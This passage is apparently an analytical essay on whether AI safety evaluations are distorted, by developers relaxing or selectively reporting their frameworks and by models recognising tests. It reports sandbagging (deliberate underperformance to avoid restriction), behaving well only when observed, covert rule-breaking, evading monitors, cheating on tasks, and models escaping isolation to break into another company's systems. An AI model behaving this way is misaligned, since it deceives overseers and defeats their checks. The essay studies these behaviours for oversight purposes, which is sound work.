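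In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how a model should move from testing to release. The company tests new models in isolation, then lets staff use them for real work, then releases them. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the checks between these stages. A safety review must examine both the model and its safeguards before the model moves on. Staff can't use a model outside isolation until it has gone through alignment tests, some of which replay records of real programming work inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

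The review followed an incident in July, when models escaped from isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The review raised the stakes of alignment tests especially. Nobody gained much by artificially improving a poor result when it only gave researchers something to study, but now a poor result can delay a product.

### Have developers bent the tests?

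There are a few documented cases, and they are of uneven quality.

The best evidence of shortened testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report, in which people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside groups had only days to examine its newest models, whereas some testers had months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may be true, but automation doesn't help with dangers that people discover only by using a model for a while.

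Companies have also changed their own requirements at convenient moments. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model was about to need. According to the change log of its safety policy, the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning people with lasting access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Anthropic presented this as a clarification. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

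A company that changes its safety rules isn't always loosening them, since it may be replacing a threshold that was badly written. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. The same month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules just as its models approached the highest level. But OpenAI was also tightening the isolation of its research systems and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

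The clearest dispute about selective reporting is over whether OpenAI complied with SB 53. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy that the law requires. In it, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not give tiers for any of them. The Midas Project alleges that this broke the law at least three times. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied, and it did publish results under its older Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. When a tier is missing, outsiders can't tell from the system card whether the model did badly.

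The record consists of only a handful of episodes, and none of them proves that a company passed a model it should have failed. We would expect to see this little evidence whether such cases were rare or well hidden, since the public mostly learns of them from the companies themselves or from unhappy staff.

OpenAI gave its own model, Astra, the worst available rating, Critical, which counts against the most cynical view. But the rating did not stop the release, so OpenAI had less to lose than it would have if Critical models were banned. Such a ban might protect people better, but it would also give the company a much stronger reason to rate its next model just below Critical.

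### How often models recognise a test

The second possible distortion comes from the model. It may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave well only for the test, as a pupil might while an inspector is in the room. A school inspector can visit unannounced, but AI tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as an invented company or a temptation that is a little too convenient.

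Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

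That study asked the models directly. Developers more often count how many times a model says unprompted that it might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, according to its September 2025 system card. A year later, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length, according to the trade site Forkast. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

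These figures don't form a single trend, because the tests differed and a more artificial test is easier to recognise. The comparison between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 is better, because one company compared two closely related models. Counting remarks also misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. This problem may be growing, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

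OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separately discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade or reward it. A model could do this without thinking that the situation is unreal, just as a programmer whose boss reviews all her code thinks about the reviewer while doing real work.

### When recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 41% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 6.3%. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 1.9%, and they may conclude that the model has become much safer even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. But if the model breaks the rule 10% of the time whether or not it recognises the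 test, they will measure 10%.

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In one, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with recognising tests. Misbehaviour then became more common in some of the tests.

In the other experiment, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide set of tests, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. The researchers then edited the model's written reasoning to add or remove such remarks. Covert actions were less common when the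 reasoning mentioned a test and more common when it did not. Some of the fall may therefore have happened because the model recognised that it might be in a test. The researchers could not say how much, and the training probably brought some real improvement as well.

Neither experiment shows that the models planned to deceive anyone. A model that has seen many tests in training may just have learned to behave carefully in such situations, much as o3 seems to have learned to cheat in training and then done the same on METR's tasks.

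OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise and harder to train for. It compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, since real tasks should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented ones. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also built some of its alignment tests after training, so they can serve as a kind of audit measure. Six days after publishing the system card, it added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

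A model could do misleadingly well on a test even if it never recognises the test and the company that trained it is honest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. If it did, the result would be ordinary score inflation.

### Telling a model that a high score will cost it something

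Only a few experiments vary the stakes directly, by changing what a model reads about the consequences of its score. The best known is in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo, 2024). Models took a multiplication test, and before starting, they could read documents about what their developers would do with the result. In one version, the developers would remove the model's skill at arithmetic if it scored above 50%. In the other, the documents gave the model a reason to do well. The problems were equally hard in both.

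Three of the models did significantly worse when a high score would bring the restriction:

| Model | Correct answers when a high score was safe | Correct answers when a high score would bring a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 20% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 82% | 62% |

This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. In the main version, the researchers had told the models to advance mathematical research, so losing their arithmetic ability would have hindered that work. The two Claude models also underperformed without this instruction. Other models in the study showed no significant difference.

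This is cleaner evidence about stakes than almost anything from schools or factories, because the same model faced the same questions and only the announced consequence changed. It is also narrower. There were only two conditions, so the results can't show whether a more severe restriction would have had a larger effect, as larger payments did in the mind game. The models are old, and long multiplication is not a dangerous skill. The models may also have treated the documents as a likely test. And o1 still got 62% right, which was above the threshold it supposedly had a reason to stay under, so its score would not have avoided the restriction.

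Newer models are more capable of sandbagging, but there is less evidence that they are inclined to do it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. These findings came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do when asked. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. There seems to be no documented case of a model sandbagging on a test that decided its own release, but this is only moderately reassuring because monitors miss the behaviour even in experiments designed to produce it.

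On a test of dangerous capabilities, both distortions tend to lower the score. A company that wants a low score has little commercial reason to investigate whether its model was holding back.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Campbell wanted outside evaluators like the one who uncovered the coaching in Texarkana, and AI companies have begun to let some in. In a 186-page report from August 2026, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, partly on the grounds that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably contain most of the harm. The company lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, because models might recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the model family being assessed.

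In October, three members of METR published their opinion of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, ran no tests of their own for the review, and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, none to its conclusions.

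METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. Capabilities are growing quickly, so METR's main reason could soon stop applying even if Anthropic's safeguards remain as good as they are now.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold such examples, which may describe security weaknesses. Whatever the motive, this is one of the better-documented cases of selective reporting, because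 anyone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

METR had raised similar doubts before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, which it thought might have weakened the alignment tests. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the company's February report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

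### More access, but not for the public

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis. In November OpenAI began a similar scheme with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, on cooling-off periods and on publication. Such rules are sensible because an evaluator who hopes to work for the company, or to be given access again next year, has something to lose from a harsh verdict.

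METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The researchers who set a threshold and those who check it can disagree in good faith about whether a model has crossed it. When they do, a company that decides alone can usually find a reasonable argument for the answer it prefers.

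METR could publish that conclusion, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and noted that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of it, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.
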